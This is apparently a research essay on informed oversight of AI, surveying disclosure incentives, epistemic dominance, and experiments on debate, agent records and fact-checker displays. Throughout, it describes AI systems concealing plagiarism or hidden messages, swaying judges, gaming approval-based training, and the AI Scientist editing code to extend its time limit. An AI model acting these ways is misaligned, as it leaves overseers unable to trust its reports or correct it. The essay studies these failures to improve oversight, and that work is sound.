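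The prosecutor gains because a verdict is all or nothing. During training, an overseer may instead rate each program by the probability that it is sound. The 60 programs that pass then get 0.5 each and the other 40 get 0, which averages 0.3. With full disclosure, 30 programs would get 1 and 70 would get 0, which also averages 0.3. By the law of iterated expectations, no choice of summary can raise a perfect Bayesian's average rating for a fixed set of outputs.

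The choice still affects training. Sound programs and faulty ones that pass the tests now earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the sound ones, and it will favor the faulty ones if they are easier to write. As the share of faulty programs grows, a careful overseer will lower her ratings for all programs that pass, but the sound and faulty ones will still earn the same reward. Her ratings can therefore be right on average and still train the AI to do worthless work.

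### Reading silence

If the AI acts to get a good rating, the overseer might get it to disclose more by treating any silence as an admission that the missing information is bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, gave the classic argument that this works on a seller who can prove how good his product is, and who can stay silent but can't lie. If buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, every seller whose product is better than the worst will prove it.

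Suppose an AI writes a ten-paragraph essay and is equally likely to have copied any number of the paragraphs, from none to all ten. It can prove the number by handing over a log of its sources, which it can't forge. If the overseer at first takes a missing log to mean five copied paragraphs, the average, any AI that copied fewer than five would gain by showing its log. Missing logs then come only from AIs that copied between five and ten paragraphs, with an average of 7.5, so those that copied five, six or seven will show theirs too. The average of the remaining three cases is nine, so an AI that copied eight shows its log, and then one that copied nine does the same. Only an AI that copied all ten has no reason to show its log. The overseer can skip these steps by assuming from the start that all ten paragraphs were copied when a log is missing.

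The argument works only if the overseer knows what the AI could have disclosed. Suppose that half the time the AI has no log at all, and the overseer can't tell when, so a missing log is often innocent. An AI with a log will show it if it copied five paragraphs or fewer and hide it if it copied six or more. When the overseer sees no log, her best estimate is about 5.9 copied paragraphs, so an AI that copied all ten gets nearly the same rating as one that copied six. She could assume ten instead, but she would then give the lowest rating to every essay whose AI had no log, including the entirely original ones.

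In this example the overseer knows which question the AI has failed to answer, but she wouldn't know this for a fault that nobody has thought of. Every report leaves countless possible faults unmentioned, so if she assumed the worst about each one, she would have to reject everything, as under Dai's strict rule.

The chain of disclosures also has to start with someone who can prove that their product is good. The Sudoku solver can prove that its solution is correct, but the maker of a clean cat picture can't prove that the picture hides no message. If 90 of 100 cat pictures are clean and 10 hide a message, nobody discloses anything, and the overseer's estimate that a given picture is clean stays at 90%.

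A developer can sometimes make it possible for the AI to show that a fault is absent. If a tamper-proof log records every document the AI opened, the whole log is evidence that it opened no others. This evidence depends on the log being complete, and it doesn't show whether the AI reproduced an essay from its weights.

### A form for faults that nobody foresaw

Taylor and colleagues asked what space of reports would be open-ended enough to expose plagiarism, steganography and some third offence that nobody had considered. The designer could use a fixed form, such as a list of sources. This gives the AI little room to argue its case, and the overseer knows what a blank entry means, so Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning can apply. But the form covers only the faults its designer thought of. Free text lets the AI describe a fault that nobody has named before, but it also lets the AI argue, flatter,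 change the subject and choose what to mention.

A designer might try to avoid both problems by having software extract the report from the AI. Taylor and colleagues survey methods that could supply such reports. Some measure how strongly each input influenced a system's output, some fit a simple linear approximation to the system's behaviour around a single case, and others replace an opaque model with a short list of rules. They also mention a framework for measuring causal influence, which could be used to report only the most influential factor in a judgement. They consider these tools a good first step, but find that none yet deals with a highly capable system that may manipulate its supervisors.

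Another reason these tools don't settle the question is that they mostly measure what influenced the output, whereas screening off concerns what bears on the output's value. The order in which the AI drafted its essay may have shaped every sentence without making the essay better or worse. A fact can also matter without influencing the output. An AI planning a patient's treatment might notice that two of the drugs interact badly and recommend them anyway, because nothing in its training penalised that. A list of influences would omit the interaction, although it is the most important thing the overseer could learn. A sufficient report therefore has to include relevant facts that the AI noticed and ignored.

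Saunders addresses a narrower task in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. He assumes that someone can describe a set of possible pieces of advice that always includes at least one that would let the overseer detect that the AI is concealing information. The set might be a list of pointers to every published text for plagiarism, or a list of every possible key for hidden messages. It can be enormous, since only one piece of advice in it has to be right. But Saunders lists describing a general set of advice among the problems to solve before his proposal could cover more general cases. Unforeseen faults are hard to report for the same reason, because nobody can list the clues to a fault without some idea of what the fault is.

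### An overseer with nothing left to learn

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later tried to describe the state the overseer should end up in, rather than the report itself. She might get there through a report, by asking questions or by inspecting the network, but she should have nothing left to learn from the AI's beliefs. He calls this epistemic dominance, and an overseer is universal if she can achieve it for every AI up to a complexity that matches her resources. No fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation, because somebody could always build a more sophisticated computation, so her resources have to grow with the AI's. Christiano hopes she needs to be only slightly more powerful than the AI she judges.

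If dominance required the overseer's beliefs to be more accurate than the AI's on every question, no overseer could achieve it, because learning something true can move an estimate away from the truth. Torsell gives an example from Janina Hosiasson, a logician who anticipated much of Good's argument in 1931. A card lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. An observer notices a mark on its back and knows that only one in five marked cards is a court card, so she rightly lowers her estimate to 20%. If the card is a king, her estimate is now further from the truth than that of someone who never saw the mark.

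Christiano therefore defines dominance from the point of view of a third party, such as the designer who has to decide whether to trust the overseer. Let E¹ stand for the overseer's expectations, E² for the AI's and E for the designer's. The overseer dominates the AI if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[ X | Φ(E¹, E²) ] = E[ E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²) ].

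Φ is something the designer might learn about what the overseer and the AI believe. Suppose he learns that the overseer gives a 10% chance that an essay is a copy, and that the AI's computation implies 95%. If his own estimate then moves even slightly from 10% towards 95%, he thinks the AI knows something the overseer doesn't, and the overseer fails the test. She passes if his estimate would stay at 10%, and if he would also agree with her about every other quantity, whatever Φ he learned.

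Dominance resembles screening off, with the overseer's beliefs in place of the report, because the AI's beliefs add nothing once the designer knows the overseer's. But it is a much stronger requirement. Screening off concerns only the value of one output, which is all a rating needs, whereas dominance covers every quantity. Dominance also covers every belief that somebody could reasonably ascribe to the AI, whether or not the AI can express it. If a chess program plays as though a pawn were worth three moves, that counts as one of its beliefs. If a program prints 1 for a number but would have printed 0 had the number been composite, it counts as knowing that the number is prime. Christiano admits that he has no precise account of which ascriptions are reasonable. His main guide is that the procedure for ascribing a belief must not itself do the difficult reasoning needed to reach it.

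Dominance still requires less than a full understanding of the AI. Asked whether the overseer needed to understand a model only well enough to be sure it was doing nothing malign, Christiano answered that she needs to understand what facts the model has learned. This standard doesn't depend on what counts as malign, but it is narrower than understanding everything the model does. The difference can be large, as his example of linear regression shows. A regression on house sales might estimate that each extra square metre adds 4,000 euros to the price. The user can read this figure and compare it with the sales records without following the arithmetic that produced it.

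A report on a more complicated system must contain more to convey what the AI knows. Christiano considers an AI that searches through programs until it finds one that predicts a set of past answers, then uses that program on new questions. The program might reason from rules such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he is lying". An overseer who can see the past answers can check that the rules explain them, come to trust the rules, and follow the same deductions herself. In this case, the report needs little more than the rules and access to the data.

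If the program instead simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside, knowing the position of every atom doesn't tell the overseer what Bob believes. She also needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which translates facts about atoms into facts about people. In his hardest case, the program fills in a large table of numbers using a mathematical rule that predicts the stock market well for no reason the overseer can follow. She has to work out what the entries stand for and learn to trust them from the program's record of success. Christiano hopes that finding the translation won't be much harder than finding the program, but he calls this discussion speculative. He worries more about opaque methods that "just work" than about AIs that design other AIs by explicit reasoning.

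Because dominance depends on the designer's point of view, it can't guarantee that the overseer is right. Christiano accepts that an AI will sometimes trick a universal overseer by luck, when an assumption she considers silly turns out to be true and the AI has relied on it. He wants the designer to have no reason to expect this. He thinks that is good enough, because the worry about AI safety is itself an expectation that something bad will happen, and a technique that removes the grounds for that expectation answers the worry. But a designer who knows little chemistry may expect good results from an AI that any chemist could see was about to cause a disaster. Christiano would be fairly content with an assurance from such a limited point of view, though he expects that a better definition won't depend on one.

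In theory, dominance protects the overseer against being swayed as well as against omissions. If an AI proposes a computer design with a working back door, a dominant overseer knows about the back door. If the design exploits a predictable flaw in her reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences, she knows about that too. Christiano adds that if she keeps reasoning in the same way, she in some sense endorses the result. This is less reassuring when the overseer is a person. The editor may know that a flattering justification raises the ratings she gives, and still give a higher rating to the next essay that comes with one.

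## Does seeing the AI's reasoning help overseers or sway them?

The editor who knowingly overrates an essay because of its flattering justification is hypothetical, but experiments can show how often real judges behave like her. According to Good's theorem, free information doesn't, on average, make an ideal reader's decisions worse, so any harm in these experiments comes from real judges falling short of that ideal.

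In most of the experiments, a judge sees an AI's answer with some of the material behind it and decides whether the answer is right, which the researchers already know. A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the material informed the judge. Suppose that unaided judges are right 70% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, and that an explanation makes them 15 points more likely to agree with the AI whatever it claims. They are then right 85% of the time when the AI is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the judges' overall accuracy rises to 79%, even though the explanation didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 70%. To distinguish help from sway, we need separate results for the cases where the AI was right and the cases where it was wrong.

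### Following an agent's steps

A computer-using agent operates a web browser and other software for someone, and usually leaves a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can find an agent's mistakes from such a record. Its three studies, conducted for Microsoft Research, used the agent Magentic-UI, and each had twelve participants from a large technology company.

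In the first study, participants could watch the agent's browser, read a description of every action and look through screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common error was that the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive. Even a complete record can leave omission errors in place if the overseer never reaches the relevant fact.

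The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants spotted 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. Each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart can show that an agent visited suitable pages in a suitable order without showing that it misread one of them.

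For the third study, the researchers added the checklist and the assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the gain in speed may be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain in accuracy came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

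The ticks on the checklist may have made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Participants could read the same claim in the old display, so the tick added no evidence, and if it made them surer of the claim, it swayed them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it separately. Confidence also rose when participants rightly rejected an answer, from 3.5 to 4.2, but fell from about 5.1 to 4.7 when they rightly accepted one. Either change could be due to chance, whereas the confidence interval for the change on wrongly accepted answers just excludes zero. Participants were free to use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a larger difference between the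 displays.

An overseer can't avoid these problems by ignoring the steps, because some faults appear only there. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent could appear to finish a task although it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The paper also mentions The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

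Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people who rarely find a fault become complacent. Their work is qualitative and does not measure this effect. If they are right, the participants in the third Microsoft study, who saw a wrong answer half the time, were probably more alert than users of a reliable agent would be.

### Evidence without the verdict

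An agent's record mixes what it found with what it claims to have done. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated the two in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim in a sentence, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. They tested it on 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. The sentences came from answers by Gemini, Google's language model.

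The fact-checker agreed with these labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was about 60%, while a majority vote of human raters reached 71%. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because they are the ones on which a developer would most want human judgement. They compared ten groups of about 70 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

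The only display that significantly improved overall accuracy showed raters the search results with the selected quotations and nothing else. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this display raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the verdict was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the verdict and its confidence were also less accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, even though the display showed that the confidence was low and included a warning that the verdict might be incorrect.

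The quotations probably did less harm because raters could weigh them for themselves. The software guaranteed that each one came from the web page, and if the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from the right passage, a rater who saw only the passage might still draw the right one. But nobody had trained this fact-checker to win the raters' approval. An AI trained to do so could choose genuine quotations that favour a false sentence, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor reports results truthfully but chooses which investigation to run. The experiment supports showing people evidence that an AI selected in good faith, but it did not test evidence selected to win approval.

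The DeepMind team also tested people and the fact-checker together, using the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and giving the other sentences to people. Accuracy over all the sentences was 89.3% when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Some of the gain with quotations may reflect practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again.

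Unaided raters from the same pool improved with practice, scoring 82.7% over the whole set in a later round, up from 75.1%. By then, the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who tests a display on beginners would therefore need to test it again once they have become skilled.

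### One adviser or two opposed ones

One of the ten groups saw two complete reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did no worse than unaided raters when the fact-checker's own verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. Their display contained twice as much text as any other, and they may have ignored it.

Other researchers have studied this arrangement at greater length as debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can often question it. Proponents of debate hope that a false case is harder to defend than to expose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the experiments of 2023 and 2024, in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the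 consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the 2023 experiments, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can correct this kind of omission error by pointing to that evidence.

How much an opposing debater helps depends on what the judge can already see. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this contrast as a sign that some of debate's success comes from debaters giving the judge missing evidence rather than from better checking.

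*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) compared debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. Half of the 68 judges doubted the scientific consensus on the disease. In each session, a judge rated a factual claim, went through three rounds with two AI advisers (debate) or one (consultancy), and rated the claim again. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it nearly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

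Under consultancy, judges' average accuracy stayed steady even though many judges changed their answers. Judges who had been wrong switched in 75% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, while judges who had been right switched in 51% of sessions when the adviser argued for a falsehood. The truth was therefore more persuasive, but judges often accepted falsehoods too. Because judges had initially been right more often than wrong, opposing advisers talked them out of 71 correct answers and into only 62.

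These results depend on the adviser being wrong about half the time. Judges finished with the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the adviser defended the truth and in 37% of the sessions where it didn't. At those rates, a lone adviser that was right 70% of the time would have done as well as the debate, provided judges trusted it just as much. Consultancy with a mostly accurate AI may therefore be less harmful than the experiment suggests. But an overseer can't tell whether this applies to her AI unless she knows how often it is right.

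The benefit of debate also varied with the judge. Judges who accepted the consensus finished at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Sceptical judges finished at 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and for the lone adviser in the consultancy condition. They recruited 507 people over five experiments, and each person judged a single question about an unfamiliar technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. These percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected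 from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The experiment gives good evidence that people learned from the debates, but weaker evidence that they ended up more accurate than the people who heard one side.

Accuracy after the debate rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' individual answers in a vote weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges brought no further improvement.

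### AI judges and shared blind spots

An opponent helps a judge only if it knows something relevant and the judge uses it. Elasky and colleagues measured both with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judges saw an answer alone, with its author's defence, or with the defence and an assessment from an independent critic, which was free to agree with the answer. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

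The author's defence made judges more likely to accept its answer, right or wrong. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

In both pairings where the critic failed to help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did much less of its own checking after a critic had contributed, and summarised the critic's opinion as though it were testimony. An uninformed critic could therefore make the judge less accurate, because it adds no knowledge and replaces some of the judge's checking, though here the net effect was about zero. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can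 suggest such a rule but not establish it. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt.

Carro and colleagues found similar variation when AI models judged their debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this might be chance. The small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is almost certainly not chance, so debate that helps people can make an AI judge perform worse.

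A more basic limit applies when the AI, its critic and its judge all have the same blind spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI systems with shared weights, data and training methods will make correlated mistakes. If three judges each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, all three miss it in fewer than 1% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 20% if they are copies that fail on the same cases. Approval from all three copies is then no stronger evidence than approval from one.

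Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges fit this warning. They gave each judge a true or a false background belief and let the panel discuss the debate it had read. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, which may be chance. In panels that mixed models from several companies, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the single-model panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer in 16.5% of cases, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to it in only 8.6%. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. The judges in the mixed panels had also received different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

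There has been less research on blind spots that two debaters share. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. This favours the truth when the debaters know it, but presumably favours the falsehood when both hold the same false belief, because the debater on the correct side is then arguing against its own view.

AI judges may also favour work that resembles their own. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and others, who found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers. A judge could overrate its own answer because it is familiar, which is sway, or because it can't detect an error that it would have made too, which is an omission error. Neutral wording might reduce the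 effect of familiarity, but only new information would expose the error. Removing the author's name might not be enough, since models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle clues in the text.

### When the ratings train the AI

In all of these experiments, researchers vary what the judge sees but keep the AI the same. During training, the AI also changes in response to the judge. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a language model's answers more convincing without making them more correct.

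Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using the approval of a judge, a weaker Gemini model, as the reward. The judge read the model's written solution but not its chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before answering. The researchers used the correct answers to track accuracy, but not for training. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

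The researchers then added a critic, trained alongside the model, which received a higher reward when the judge approved less of the solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The difference between the peaks is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. When the researchers instructed the models to mislead the judge, training still raised accuracy to similar peaks.

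The critic was instructed by default to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors. Shortening critiques may therefore keep them from swaying the judge by length, at the risk of omitting what the judge needs.

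Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. This gives some support to Christiano's doubt, raised in his exchange with Dai, that a hint would always be enough to pass on what an AI knows.

Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and others that had less success. Debate training also made solutions more accurate in that work, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The difference may be because the Wells team used easier problems, most of which their model could solve from the start. Both experiments used mathematics, where an objection is either sound or not.

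### Comparing what an overseer might see

The table sets out what these experiments support for each kind of material, and what limits its use elsewhere.

| What the judge sees | What the experiments support | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Unaided raters did about as well as raters who saw a full explanation (Jain and colleagues), but training on a judge's approval of the output came to reward wrong answers (Kenton and colleagues) | Poorly to long tasks, where a shortcut may leave no trace in the result |
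| Evidence | Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (Jain and colleagues) | Best to factual questions, with raters who still need help and an AI that selects in good faith |
| Steps | People missed errors in full records, and a sensible-looking procedure led them to accept wrong answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Uncertain: twelve people in each study, and an unusually high share of wrong answers |
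| Explanation from one side | It helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong (Jain and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues) | Depends on how often the AI is right, which an overseer may not know |
| Explanation with an opponent | People usually gained, and AI judges gained when the critic knew more than they did (Elasky and colleagues) | Poorly where both sides share a blind spot |
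| Verdict with confidence | It made raters less accurate when the verdict was wrong, but helped to decide which cases needed a person (Jain and colleagues) | Only to an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy |

Evidence has the best record of helping overseers, but a quotation that settles whether a sentence is accurate can't settle whether a research plan is promising. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that large bodies of research are difficult to judge because many results depend on the same assumptions. If ten experiments all rely on one faulty measuring method, a critic that checks each experiment against its own data may find nothing wrong, and a judge who counts ten independent successes will be far too confident. The paper argues that current debate methods have no good way to handle such correlated evidence.

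Small tasks also have fixed standards, which everyday work often lacks. In the first Microsoft study, one participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of six recipes and decided this was good enough. Others changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. If an explanation persuades an overseer that an essay should be judged by its argument rather than its style, her rating may rise because the AI swayed her, or because she now understands her own standards better. Accuracy scores can't distinguish these two causes when there is no answer key.

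Answer keys may become scarce even for factual questions. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to get harder to collect as AI systems improve. Without such labels, researchers could still measure how much a display changes people's ratings, but not whether it makes those ratings more accurate.

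## How could an AI be trained to report what counts against its own output?

The quotations that helped DeepMind's raters came from a fact-checker that was not rewarded for their approval. An AI trained on its overseer's ratings needs an incentive to show the overseer evidence that will lower its rating.

An obvious reason is a bonus. In 2016 Christiano considered giving the AI the sum of two terms:

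reward = B(x, y, r) + λ·Info

B is the rating, Info measures how much the overseer learned from the report, and λ (lambda) is the AI's reward per unit of information.

### A bonus for disclosure

Suppose an essay gets a rating of 1 if the report names no sources. Each source the report names lowers the rating by 0.1 and counts as one unit of information. An AI that discloses j sources then earns

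1 − 0.1j + λj = 1 + (λ − 0.1)j.

The AI discloses nothing if λ is below 0.1, because each disclosure then lowers its total reward. If λ is above 0.1, each disclosure raises the total, so the AI copies from as many sources as it can to have more to disclose.

| Essay | Reward at λ = 0.05 | Reward at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Copied from ten sources, none disclosed | 1 | 1 |
| Copied from ten sources, all disclosed | 0.5 | 1.5 |

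The original essay never comes out ahead. At λ = 0.05 it ties with the hidden copy, which will win if it reads better. At λ = 0.15 the original loses to the disclosed copy, and at λ = 0.1 all three essays earn 1. If the bonus fully offsets the score lost by admitting a fault, an essay that admits the fault earns at least as much as one without it.

Christiano traced the problem to the sum, which is the same for an output that needs no explanation and one whose explanation the AI has withheld, because both get a high rating and no bonus. The overseer would like to reward the AI for the share of the relevant information it reports. An empty report would be complete for an original essay but would omit ten sources for the copied one. But to calculate that share, she would have to know how many sources the AI used, which is what she wanted to learn from the report.

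### Separate rewards for the output and the report

Christiano also considered training the output only for its rating and the report only for its informativeness. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make each of the AI's choices more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Write G(y) for the change to the network's weights that would make the output more likely, and G(r) for the same with the report. Training on the sum then changes the weights by

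B·G(y) + B·G(r) + λ·Info·G(y) + λ·Info·G(r).

The term B·G(r) teaches the AI to write reports that raise its rating, and λ·Info·G(y) teaches it to produce outputs that give it plenty to disclose. Dropping those two leaves

B·G(y) + λ·Info·G(r).

This gives the right result in the essay example. Naming sources no longer counts against the report, so the report lists them all. An essay copied from ten sources therefore gets a rating of 0, and the AI does best by copying from none.

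Christiano still had doubts about the shortened formula. The full formula trains the AI to increase the sum, but the shortened one doesn't in general maximize any quantity, so training isn't guaranteed to converge, or to produce a good result if it does.

The output also scores higher when the report misses something. Suppose again that the AI's own essay scores 6, and that a disguised copy scores 9 if the overseer doesn't learn its source and 0 if she does. When the AI copies from a database, it always names the source in its report, so the copy scores 0. When it copies from memory, it can identify the source only one time in five, so the copies average 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is more than its own essay scores. Training will therefore favour copying from memory, even though every report was as informative as the AI could make it.

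A second model, whose reward doesn't depend on how the output is rated, could read the first model's computation and write the report. But the computation is as opaque to the second model as to the overseer, even though that model is also a network. Someone would have to train it on computations paired with the facts they contain, and nobody has such pairs for facts the overseer can't find herself. If she rewards it for whatever she finds informative, it will learn to point out the faults she can recognise, and she still won't know whether an empty report means there was nothing to find.

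### Rare checks with large penalties

The overseer could instead remove the AI's incentive to conceal problems. Saunders's proposal assumes a list of advice that always contains at least one useful piece. The overseer draws from the list at random and uses what she draws to examine the output. She will usually find nothing, but when she finds something forbidden, she imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

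Suppose the library has a million books, the AI copied from one of them, and the overseer checks ten at random. She finds the source with probability 1/100,000. If copying gains the AI 1 point, its average profit is

1 − penalty/100,000,

so the penalty has to exceed 100,000. In the oracle model with 100-bit seeds, an overseer who tried one random seed would need a penalty of about 10³⁰.

With penalties this large, her own mistakes do a lot of harm. If she wrongly accuses one original essay in 10,000, original essays lose 10 points on average, ten times what copying could gain. The AI will then choose its essays mainly to avoid false alarms. Saunders imagines an AI that can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. Because so many books discuss Shakespeare, an original essay about him could resemble one of them by accident. The AI therefore picks the blog post, even if the Shakespeare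 essay would be worth more.

The penalties may also come too rarely for the AI to learn from them. An AI that copies 10,000 essays has a 90% chance of never being caught, so an algorithm that learns only from the rewards it has received would learn to copy. Saunders therefore has to assume that the AI can correctly model the reward scheme, including penalties it has never received.

He also points out that the AI can reduce its expected penalty by making its faults harder to detect. His remedy is to raise the penalty as the chance of detection falls, so that a better-hidden fault carries a larger penalty when the overseer finds it. Because this chance is hard to calculate for each output, Saunders suggests underestimating it, which makes the penalty too large rather than too small. This keeps the deterrent but only partly corrects the AI's excessive caution.

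Later experiments give some support to the worry about hiding. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that training language models against a lie detector can make them either more honest or more evasive. Deception fell when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the models learned from answers they hadn't generated during that training, and when a strong penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Saunders's overseer falls far short of the first condition, since she catches only one copy in 100,000.

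A more general version of his scheme lets the AI attach a report and forbids misleading explanations. The overseer punishes the AI if some other explanation would have made the output look worse. She might draw her advice from locations in a record of the AI's memory, or from all possible texts up to some great length. Most of these texts would be gibberish she could ignore, but Saunders notes that some might convince her that a perfectly safe output is forbidden. Such a text would sway her, and the penalty is large enough for this to matter even if she almost never draws one.

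He also suggests stopping an AI at random moments to see whether it is planning to disable its off switch or hide information. This requires an AI that starts out safe and transparent, and an overseer who can detect any attempt to change that.

### An overseer who learns from past reports

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders also proposes rewarding the AI with the sum of a rating and a bonus for information, but changes both terms. The overseer rates the output before reading the AI's report on it, using what she has learned from earlier reports. The bonus covers only information she couldn't have worked out from those earlier reports.

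Suppose the AI submits a disguised copy and explains the disguise. The first time, the essay gets a 9 and the explanation earns a bonus. If the AI uses the same trick again, the overseer recognises it, so the essay gets a 0 and the explanation earns nothing because it is no longer new. The AI never loses by explaining the trick, because the overseer has already rated the essay. It also gains nothing by saving a trick for later, because training treats each task as a separate episode.

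Saunders lists several weaknesses of this scheme. The AI earns a high reward only once for each kind of explanation, which makes explaining much harder to learn. It may also master a trick long before it can explain the trick well enough, and nobody can detect the problem in the meantime. The scheme also fails for tricks whose explanations don't carry over to other cases. Knowing how the AI reorders paragraphs would help the overseer judge the next essay, but knowing the name of one obscure book it copied from would help only if the AI copied from that book again.

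Saunders, in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, describes an experiment that could measure how much an AI chooses to reveal. The AI has to censor data, for example by rewriting job applications so that nobody can infer the applicant's sex, while changing them as little as possible. The overseer is told the applicant's sex for half of the censored applications and tries to predict it for the rest. The AI gets more reward when the overseer's predictions are less accurate. But the experimenter also gives the AI the goal of hiding each applicant's sex in the application, using a code that the AI's own decoding network can read.

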